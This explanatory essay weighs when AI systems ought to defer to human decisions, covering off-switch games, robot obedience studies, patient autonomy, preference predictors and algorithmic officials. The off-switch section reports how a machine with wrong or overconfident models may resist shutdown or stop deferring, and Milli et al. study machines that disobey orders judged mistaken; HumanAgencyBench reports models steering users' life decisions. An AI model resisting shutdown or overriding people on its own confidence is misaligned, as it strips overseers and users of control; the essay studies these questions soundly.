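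In the game, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or veto it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. On average, acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the machine waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision gives the machine information about what she wants.

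Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if her error rate, e, is below 40%, which is also the machine's chance of being wrong if it acts at once. This is the same rule as before, for the case where asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, her error rate has to be below 30%.

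The limit on human error gets stricter as the machine assigns a higher probability to its action being good. If that probability is 95%, the machine should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. This makes sense in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler would probably misuse an off switch.

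People also tend to make more mistakes when less is at stake. The researchers model this by assuming that the person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but about 45% when 1 point is. A machine that asked about everything would therefore get its least reliable answers on trivial questions.

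Designers can't solve the problem just by making a machine very unsure of what people want. Such a machine would be more likely to wait, but it would also be worse at choosing what to propose, especially if it had many options.

### Orders that seem mistaken

The game involves a single decision, but a machine that serves someone for months can learn what they usually want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that it would be a mistake for such a machine to always obey. For example, a woman who has ordered decaf every night for a month might one night press the button for ordinary coffee. A machine that works out her preferences from her past orders can correct some of her slips, while one that always obeys will carry out every slip.

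They measure the benefit as

advantage = average value of what the machine does − average value of following the order

When a machine obeys an order, it does exactly as well as one that always obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

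The result depends on the machine having the right model. Perhaps the woman has a report to finish and needs to stay awake. If the machine's model leaves out deadlines, it will treat her order as a slip and bring decaf. Likewise, a hospital system whose model leaves out weddings might treat the man's wish to go home as a mistake. In simulations, machines whose models left out things that people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Including irrelevant things in the model did much less harm. It made machines more obedient, but they still did better than machines that always obeyed.

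Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards models that include too much, and starting with a trial period in which the machine always obeys. During the trial, the machine checks whether its model could explain each order taken on its own. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. They eventually want machines that can judge when to obey, but until then they prefer too much obedience to too little.

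The off-switch result has a similar weakness. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey showed that a machine with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality may still resist being switched off. A related objection is that a machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the research organisation MIRI and gives the example of a machine that is 99% sure, which would no longer defer to a person who is wrong 2% of the time.

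If the machine's 99% is well calibrated, overruling her leads to better results on average. But if the 99% is wrong, the machine would stop consulting the person who could have corrected it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, suggests giving the machine strictly ranked goals instead of relying on its uncertainty, with keeping the off switch working ranked above being useful. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to do what is best for the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

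### When each side knows something

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that deletes a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

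| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, without being able to say whether it is old or new, the user should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. This is worth 1 on average. The user does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off if the machine doesn't always defer to her.

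But if the assistant could tell her which type of code it has, she could make the right choice in all four situations, which would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision alone. They also found cases where a little more communication leads to less deference. In the case of the man with chest pain, the hospital can fairly easily pass on everything it knows, including his 12% risk, how much staying would reduce it and what the treatment involves. He would find it much harder to describe everything he cares about to an algorithm.

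### Helping people work out what they want

Asking people about their objectives works less well if they can't name them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that decision-makers often struggle to list all their objectives. A language model could suggest some they missed.

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini to list objectives for six organisational and policy problems, such as how to evacuate large buildings and which new drugs a company should develop. They scored the lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, using experts' published lists for comparison. The individual objectives were mostly good, with median scores of 5 or more for being measurable and easy to understand. But the lists as a whole scored only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. For example, the lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers.

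The model also often listed means as if they were ends. For self-driving cars, it listed a short response time, which matters mainly because it makes the cars safer. Someone who counted both response time and safety would count much of the same benefit twice. Telling the model to leave out means made little difference.

On two of the problems, the researchers also gave the model step-by-step guidance and an expert's criticism of its first list. The new lists were shorter and much less repetitive. But the completeness score rose from 3 to 4 on one problem and fell from 5 to 4.5 on the other, so the guidance and criticism didn't clearly help the model find missing objectives.

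In MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), Simon concludes that deciding what truly matters "remains a human task". The study is weak evidence for this because it used experts' lists of objectives as the standard, so the model could hardly have beaten them. It also used GPT-4o Mini, a small, old model, although the researchers report similar results from larger models of the time. Ralph Keeney, who developed this way of setting objectives, thought two of the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a serious analysis. The study didn't cover personal decisions, where no expert's list could serve as the standard.

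Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list before looking at the model's, so that its suggestions don't limit their thinking. They should then merge the two lists, improve the result with the model's help and check that it covers everything important. The man with chest pain could do a quick version of this by saying what worries him and then reading a list of what other patients have cared about.

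Some choices would remain difficult even with a perfect list. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses transformative choices, in which people can't know beforehand which option will be best for them. Having a first child is a common example, since it may change what someone cares about. Villiger argues that AI can't supply the missing knowledge. If nobody can estimate the expected loss on either side, the rule for deferral can't settle who should decide.

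## Why a person's own decision may count even when it is less accurate

A teacher has early cancer of the voice box. An algorithm trained on data from thousands of earlier patients estimates her chance of a cure at 80% with surgery to remove her voice box and 70% with radiotherapy, which would spare it. She chooses radiotherapy.

This needn't be a mistake, because the algorithm predicts only cures and she also cares about being able to talk. Suppose she values a cure that keeps her voice at 1, a cure that loses it at v and no cure at 0. The operation is then worth 0.8 × v to her and radiotherapy is worth 0.7, so radiotherapy is the better choice if v is below 0.875.

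But suppose a second algorithm, trained on how patients felt years later, predicts that her v will turn out to be 0.95, because people who lose their voice adapt better than they expect. The operation would then be worth 0.76 and radiotherapy 0.70, so she is choosing the worse option by her own standards. Her doctor explains this, and she still wants radiotherapy. If the decision should still be hers, the reason can't be that she knows better than the algorithm which treatment will be better for her.

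### The argument

The case for leaving it to her has three steps:

1. Some decisions belong to a particular person, and whether to have an operation on your own throat is one of them.
2. That person is entitled to make the decision whether or not they would choose best.
3. So nobody else gains the entitlement just by being able to choose better, and neither does an algorithm.

The conclusion follows from the other two claims. Similarly, your savings remain yours to control even if a neighbour would invest them better. People who reject the argument have to deny that the decision is hers, or say that she loses the right to make it when she chooses badly enough.

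We can test the idea by imagining an algorithm that predicts with certainty which treatment she would choose. If the hospital relies on it and treats her without asking, she gets the treatment she would have picked, but the hospital still seems to have wronged her because she never agreed. We may object partly because asking would have been easy, or because no real algorithm is that good, but those reasons probably don't explain the whole reaction.

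Her decision in this example also counts partly because it concerns her body. Operating on a capable adult without consent is generally an assault, even if it cures her. Her right to refuse treatment is much stronger than any right to receive it, since she usually can't make surgeons perform an operation they think is useless. Decisions about careers or savings may be just as personal, but they don't have this extra protection.

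### Which reasons depend on accuracy

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for leaving people to run their own lives. One is that a person cares more about their own well-being than anyone else does and knows their own feelings and circumstances far better, so outsiders who interfere will probably get it wrong. This argument about accuracy was a good reason not to let a Victorian magistrate decide, but it fails for the teacher if the second algorithm predicts her feelings better than she can.

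Mill's other ground is individuality. He thought people develop judgement and character by making choices, and that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". Even an algorithm that chose perfectly for a patient would deprive her of that practice and of a choice that was her own. The argument therefore applies even if she chooses badly this time. It is limited, though, because a single decision about cancer won't develop her judgement much, and if she dies of the cancer she can't make any later choices.

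In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that A has authority over B if B would better follow the reasons that already apply to B by obeying A than by relying on B's own judgement. The algorithm meets this condition if the teacher would do better by obeying it.

But Raz adds a second condition, which he calls the independence condition: it must be more important to decide the matter correctly than to decide it for yourself. Choosing a dose of radiation meets this condition, since patients gain nothing from working out their own dose, but choosing a husband doesn't, even if a matchmaker has an excellent record. The teacher's decision seems closer to choosing a husband, because it will shape how she works and talks to people for the rest of her life. However, the condition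 doesn't settle which decisions meet it, and someone who thinks survival is what counts in medicine could accept Raz's whole theory and still favour the algorithm.

In *The Significance of Choice*, T. M. Scanlon (1986) distinguishes three ways in which having a choice can be valuable. He begins with a restaurant menu. Choosing from it has instrumental value because it is usually a good way to get food you like. The choice has less of this value if you don't know the cuisine, are drunk, or are trying to impress your companions with your French. Instrumental value also depends on how well the alternatives would work. It would disappear if the waiter could predict your tastes perfectly, so it depends entirely on accuracy.

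His later book, *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), calls the other two kinds representative and symbolic. A choice has representative value when the result means something because of who chose it. His examples include choosing a present and furnishing your own home, which you may want to do yourself even if a decorator would do it better. A choice has symbolic value when denying it to you would mark you as less competent than other people. The teacher might feel marked in this way if her hospital let every other patient decide.

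Her choice can have either kind of value even if she chooses badly, but both kinds depend on circumstances. If she were choosing between two almost identical antibiotics, her choice would reflect nothing about her. And if every hospital let algorithms choose everyone's treatment, nobody would be singled out as incompetent, so that part of the symbolic value might fade as customs changed.

Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong. For example, a lottery winner may be wrong to spend everything on racehorses and champagne and give nothing to a desperate charity, but others still have no right to stop him. If rights protected only morally correct choices, we would be free to choose only in trivial matters, such as the colour of our socks. The same reasoning applies to unwise choices, so a patient's right to choose a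 treatment must include the right to choose one the algorithm doesn't recommend.

Waldron's argument doesn't depend on accuracy. It shows that if the teacher has a right to decide, that right includes making bad decisions. It doesn't establish that she has the right, so it needs support from something like Mill's individuality or Scanlon's representative value. The argument also allows her doctor to tell her that she is making a mistake.

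### Objections

A paternalist would say that the teacher's own future is at stake, and that respect for her seems an odd reason not to overrule her if she will probably wish someone had. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people err so predictably in pursuing their own goals that the law should sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes. She would allow this only where it serves the person's own long-term goals and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

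Defenders of the three-step argument can accept part of this. Hardly anyone builds their life around not wearing a seat belt, so a law that makes people wear one takes away little of what Mill or Scanlon valued. Losing your voice, however, can change the life you have built. The doctor can also try to persuade the teacher and still leave the decision to them. But this reply means accepting that some people will die because others respected their decisions, and anyone who thinks survival outweighs everything else will reject it.

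Another objection is that decisions affect other people. A man with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment puts his neighbours at risk, and Mill allowed society to interfere to prevent harm to others. This limits which decisions belong to one person, but it doesn't make accuracy the test for those that do. It can be hard to tell which decisions these are, because the teacher may have young children who need her to survive. Most people would say that she owes her children serious thought, but not that they or their father could order the operation. A bail judge's decision mainly concerns a stranger's life, so the argument for leaving it to the judge would need a different basis.

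The argument still allows her to let an algorithm choose, because deciding who will decide is one way of using the entitlement. She might be exhausted and tell her doctor to do whatever the algorithm recommends. That differs from the hospital using the algorithm without asking her, even if the treatment is the same. She should know what the algorithm is designed to achieve, though, and be able to change her mind before the operation. Mill thought that nobody could sell themselves into slavery, because that single act would end their freedom. Permanently handing all your decisions to an algorithm would raise the same problem.

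### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have measured how much people want to decide for themselves even when doing so doesn't improve the result. This desire is hard to distinguish from overconfidence, because people who wrongly think they'll choose better also have a reason to keep control.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired people and let one of each pair either keep control of a project or delegate it to the other. They found the terms on which each person was just willing to delegate. Later they offered the same person two lotteries with the same odds and payouts as keeping control and delegating, but with no decision attached. On average, people valued the delegation lottery about 17% more than the control lottery, so they had been giving up about that much to keep control.

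In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately estimated how likely each of them was to get it right. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from these bets. For example, someone who bets on themselves when they think they have a 60% chance of being right and their partner has a 66% chance gives up 9% of their expected winnings.

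People seem to give up money knowingly to make their own decisions. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) gave participants all the information they needed to earn the most money. The participants still paid to control their own payoffs, whether they stood to gain or lose, and they appeared to know that this cost them money.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a newer method that gives people no reason to care which option is chosen. They asked 1,422 people to make ten choices between lotteries, and used the answers to find, for each person, two lotteries that the person liked equally. They then measured how much the person would pay to choose between those two instead of having somebody else choose.

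| Attitude to choosing | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | – |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Participants paid 5.0% on average to keep the choice. The roughly half whose answers were highly consistent paid an average of 5.6%, so errors in finding the two equally attractive lotteries don't seem to explain the payment.

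When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average amount people paid fell by half. So they were paying partly to stop another person from choosing for them. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants delegated too little to both an AI system and a human, even when they knew that both performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be a wish to decide for oneself.

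The wish to decide for oneself also depends on how much effort deciding takes. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and found that those who had to think about their choice, including experienced decision-makers, became more willing to let someone else make it. A patient who insists on choosing her own treatment might be more willing to let someone else choose after she has read the leaflets.

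These experiments give some support to Mill's and Scanlon's view that people value choosing for its own sake, although small bets are very different from cancer treatment. They don't show that people have a right to choose. A slightly larger gain in accuracy can outweigh a preference worth 5% or 15% of a payoff, but according to the three-step argument, greater accuracy isn't enough to justify taking a decision away from someone. Patients also have the same right to choose whether they would pay to choose or pay to avoid it.

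### When the person lacks information

Doctors usually need a patient's informed consent, which means she must have relevant information about the treatment, be able to understand it and agree freely. This seems to be a problem for the argument that her entitlement to decide doesn't depend on choosing well, because it is then unclear why it should matter how much she knows.

Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests an answer. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back. He doesn't want to fall into the river, and he hasn't chosen to risk it because he doesn't know about the danger, so stopping him doesn't go against anything he has decided. But if he knows the bridge might collapse and wants to take the risk, Mill thought others should warn him and then let him cross.

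Likewise, if nobody tells the teacher that the operation will remove her voice box, she can't consent to losing it. Once she understands what each treatment involves and roughly how likely it is to work, further facts may improve her choice without making it any more her own. A patient who has read 40 papers on throat cancer has no greater right to decide about her own throat than one who has had a clear conversation with a doctor.

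English law makes much the same distinction. In 1993 a court heard the case of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. A surgeon thought he had a 15% chance of surviving without the amputation. The court upheld his refusal because it found that he could understand the facts, believe them and weigh them up. He survived, but the ruling would have been just as sound if he had died.

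In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would think important. The case concerned Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, and the baby was seriously injured. The obstetrician had wrongly treated a decision that belonged to the patient as a purely medical one.

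In both Mill's example and the Montgomery case, somebody else had the missing fact, and the remedy was to share it with the person and leave the decision to them. When nobody has the fact, such as whether a particular tumour will respond to radiotherapy, the doctor can only tell the patient that the outcome is uncertain. Patients agree to uncertain treatments every day, and nobody else has a better claim to decide just because the patient can't know the outcome.

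But the chance to read something isn't always enough. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* describes someone with a deadline who clicks "Agree" on pages of software terms without reading them. The person makes a choice, but in conditions that give it little value. Similarly, if a hospital mentioned the loss of her voice only on page 30 of a consent form, the teacher's signature would hardly amount to informed consent.

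### When the patient cannot decide

If the teacher is unconscious, nobody can inform her or ask what she wants. Most American states then tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that in many parts of the world surrogates must make the decision the patient would have made, rather than the one they themselves prefer or think best. This standard is called substituted judgement. It requires surrogates to predict the patient's choice, and researchers can test how accurate those predictions are.

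Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes by asking people what they would want in imaginary situations, such as being in a coma with little hope of recovery, and asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than surrogates.

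Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most Americans say they want, using no facts about the patient's personality or beliefs. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

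Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version in 2014, the patient preference predictor, which would also use facts such as age, sex and religion. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first one to use machine learning, with data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Their three models predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than people's own partners.

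That is still wrong for about three people in ten, and it covers only one question. Talking about the patient's wishes might also help relatives more than Shalowitz and colleagues found. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reviews studies of dementia and similar conditions, in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. One of those studies found that surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and another found that surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

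Some critics object to the predictor even if it is accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not correlations with her age or race. In response to this kind of objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), which would be a language model trained on material by or about the patient, such as her messages.

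Nobody has fully built and tested a personalised predictor of patient preferences yet. In a later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite a study that used long interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would match 68%, not 85%. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge, no method can be checked against the real wishes of someone who is unconscious.

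The other dispute is about who may decide. The 2024 paper opens with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive. A predictor could give them more evidence. Earp and colleagues think that families should normally be free to choose whether to use it, and that relatives and doctors should remain responsible for the decision. Critics worry that an exhausted family would find it hard to reject a numerical prediction.

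In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny patients expensive care.

The three-step argument doesn't justify giving relatives this authority, because the decision belonged to the patient. Any claim they have needs another basis. If she appointed her husband, he is carrying out her own decision about who should decide, even if he predicts her wishes badly. If she appointed nobody, his claim rests either on what the decision means for him or on how well he can predict her wishes, which may be no better than a simple rule can. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision is made or who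 makes it, and they suggest finding out what patients think. That seems right, since patients can settle the question in advance by saying whether they would prefer a relative or a predictor.

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to follow a patient's deeper values, not every choice she would have made. For example, they wouldn't withhold a drip from an unconscious patient just because she used to refuse one out of an extreme fear of needles. That may well be kinder, but it replaces her likely decision with a better one, which the three-step argument rules out when a patient is awake and capable of deciding.

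One way to avoid much of this is to use the predictor to draft an advance directive, a document in which people record their wishes before they lose the ability to decide. The patient could then correct the draft and sign it. Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss, propose this approach. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) also favours digital tools that help people make choices over tools that infer what they would have chosen. A draft that gets three answers in ten wrong could still be useful, because the patient could correct them.

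### Asking an AI system for facts or for a decision

A patient can believe everything an AI system tells her about a treatment and still make her own choice. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines when people should defer to AI about what to believe. On one view, which he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them.

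The case for deferring to an AI system is based on track records. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time about whether tumours will respond to radiotherapy, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 27 of them. If the doctor overrules the AI at random in half of their disagreements, her accuracy will be 80%, compared with 90% if she always accepts its answer.

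Lange rejects preemptionism because AI systems can miss things that the user knows, and because they often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. He thinks AI output should count as strong evidence alongside the user's own reasons. In practice, a user should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider if:

- the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
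- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant information that the system probably hasn't considered.

These conditions are sensible, but the last one is Meehl's broken-leg exception and has the same weakness, because people tend to see exceptions where there are none. Bail judges who overrode an algorithm presumably thought they had good reasons, but most of them made its predictions worse. Lange also argues that having to look for such exceptions will keep experts' skills from fading. He accepts that few current systems are good enough for experts to defer to them by default.

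Raz's independence condition helps explain why facts and choices need different treatment. The teacher gains little by working out her own cure rates, so she should normally accept the 80% and the 70%. She should also take seriously the prediction that she would get used to losing her voice, since that is a factual claim about her future. But these predictions don't settle which risk she should take. She can accept all three and still choose radiotherapy without contradicting the AI.

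People can easily lose the distinction when they use a language model, because they can ask the same system for the cure rates and then for a decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on whether they left important decisions to the user. In each of 500 AI-written messages, a user asked the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the answer. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies.

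| Developer | Average score for leaving the decision to the user |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

Scores also differed widely between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 only 3.5%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the scores may not describe current models.

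Low scores are less worrying than they look. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user being under stress. The scores therefore measure how models respond to pressure, not how they normally behave. Users can also ignore a model's recommendation, so recommending something isn't the same as deciding it. The researchers assume that people shouldn't rely on today's models for such decisions after a single message. This is reasonable, but partly because the model knows so little about the user, which is a concern about accuracy. They warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

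Another of their tests is closer to the teacher's situation. Users described a choice between following an unusual value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and getting something conventional, such as more money. The test measured whether models accepted the value or steered users towards the conventional benefit, which a model can do even while telling them the decision is theirs. Anthropic's models had the lowest average score, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

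Developers' published guidelines mostly favour the user's choice. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It can voice concerns, but should then respect the person's wishes. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, forbid the models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users.

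Such principles leave some room for judgement when a user asks the model to choose. If the teacher asked which treatment to have, a good reply would give both cure rates, tell her that many people adapt to losing their voice, ask how much she would mind losing hers, and explain which treatment best fits her answer. This would be better than refusing to answer, which would ignore what she wanted, or just telling her to have the operation, which would ignore the loss of her voice.

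## Whether officials' judgement about other people has the same claim

The woman with cancer of the voice box may choose the less promising treatment because it is her throat. A judge who jails a defendant when the odds favour release doesn't have that justification, because the defendant is the one who goes to jail. The same is true of a caseworker who stops someone's benefits or an examiner who sets a pupil's grade. Officials may learn from such decisions and care a great deal about them, but that gives nobody else a reason to accept a worse decision.

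Accuracy should count for more when officials judge other people than when people make decisions about their own lives. Raz's independence condition protects choices that it is important to make for yourself, and an official's decision to jail a stranger is not such a choice.

Suppose a court detains 200 of every 1,000 defendants. If judges choose whom to detain, 150 of the 200 would have behaved well if released, compared with 130 if an algorithm chooses. Leaving the choice to judges therefore keeps 20 more harmless people in jail before trial, and anyone who wants a person to decide has to explain what those 20 get in return.

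### A fact nobody planned for

A benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses three appointments without a valid excuse. One woman missed hers because she was donating a kidney to her brother. The office's software has boxes for illness and bereavement but not for organ donation, so it stops her payments. A sensible caseworker would see that the rule wasn't meant for her.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the value at stake individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Computer scientists use the similar-sounding term "individual fairness" for treating similar people similarly. The software met that standard, since it treated the kidney donor like everyone else with the same entries. Binns (2019), in *On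 the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that individual justice contradicts individual fairness, because it rules out the comparisons that individual fairness requires.

But people probably generalise too. The caseworker knows that giving a kidney is a better excuse than getting a haircut because she knows something about operations and families in general. A judge who thinks "men like this always come back" is also judging a defendant by what other people did.

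The claim that only a person can take in an unforeseen fact has also become weaker. It was true of software that accepted only fixed fields, but a language model can read the woman's letter about her brother. Models often fail to ask for facts that matter, so one might not ask why she missed the appointments, but a busy caseworker might not ask either.

Exceptions can also be unfair. Binns warns that officials may apply their judgement unevenly, so that some people get individual justice and others don't. A claimant who writes a good letter may keep her payments while one with an equally good excuse but poor English loses them. The argument is still a good reason to let somebody or something consider facts the rule leaves out and depart from it. But that is mostly the broken-leg argument again, and it doesn't help the 20 extra detainees if the judges' exceptions are usually wrong.

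### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines made better decisions. They accept that the usual defence, that people catch errors machines miss, "will wear thin as technology evolves". Their alternative is role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be liable to have such decisions made about them.

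Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be on trial herself, with him on the jury. Knowing this should make her take his side of the case seriously, and it makes the verdict something that equal citizens do to one another. A machine can't be put on trial, so they say that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants.

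This fits juries well, but most officials aren't jurors. An immigration officer who was born a citizen of the country they work for will probably never have to ask it for asylum, and a 50-year-old examiner isn't going to sit school exams again. If officials had to meet this condition, many humans would fail it too.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters only because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop officials from imposing what they wouldn't accept themselves, it might be enough that the politicians who approve an AI judge's rules are also subject to them.

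In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten as many prison sentences as a merciful judge does, though they would deny that this was mercy. They may be right about the word, but a prisoner released a year early has got most of what he wanted. The argument seems strongest for serious criminal trials, where a community condemns one of its members, and weak for school grades or housing lists.

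### Reasons and someone to answer for them

People who lose a case usually want to know why and want someone to complain to. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes a public agency that sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain the rule behind it. Yao argues that even an AI system that does every task flawlessly would lack the authority to choose the purposes it serves or to decide whose interests count. However, Yao defines the imagined system as lacking this authority, so the argument can't show that no AI system could ever have it.

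Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls a system legitimate if the people under its power widely believe that it holds that power rightfully. This is different from being entitled to the power, since a population can accept a usurper or reject a fairly elected government. It still matters in practice, because people who see a decision as arbitrary are less willing to go along with it, even if it is correct.

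Abiri proposes public rules made by institutions that people already recognise, reasons they can understand, and an impartial review when they object. Where nobody can explain an individual output, he would accept substitutes such as published principles and a short letter in plain language. None of this requires a person to make the first decision. The benefits office could let software decide, then write to the kidney donor with the reasons and have a caseworker hear her appeal.

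Governments already supervise decision-makers they don't fully understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, gives the example of expert agencies, which know more about their subjects than the legislatures that create them or the courts that review them. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency set the right limit for a chemical, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up afterwards. Caputo thinks similar rules could apply to AI systems.

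Human officials would often fail the same test. A judge can give fluent reasons for jailing someone without knowing what led her to do it. In the bail study, the weaker judges' release rates fell after an unrelated defendant committed a serious crime, and presumably none of them gave that as a reason. An auditor can change one entry in the kidney donor's file and rerun the program to see whether the decision changes, but nobody can check a caseworker's decision this way. Cox (2026) also doubts that explanation favours human deciders, but gives their defenders a new reason to doubt that machines decide better.

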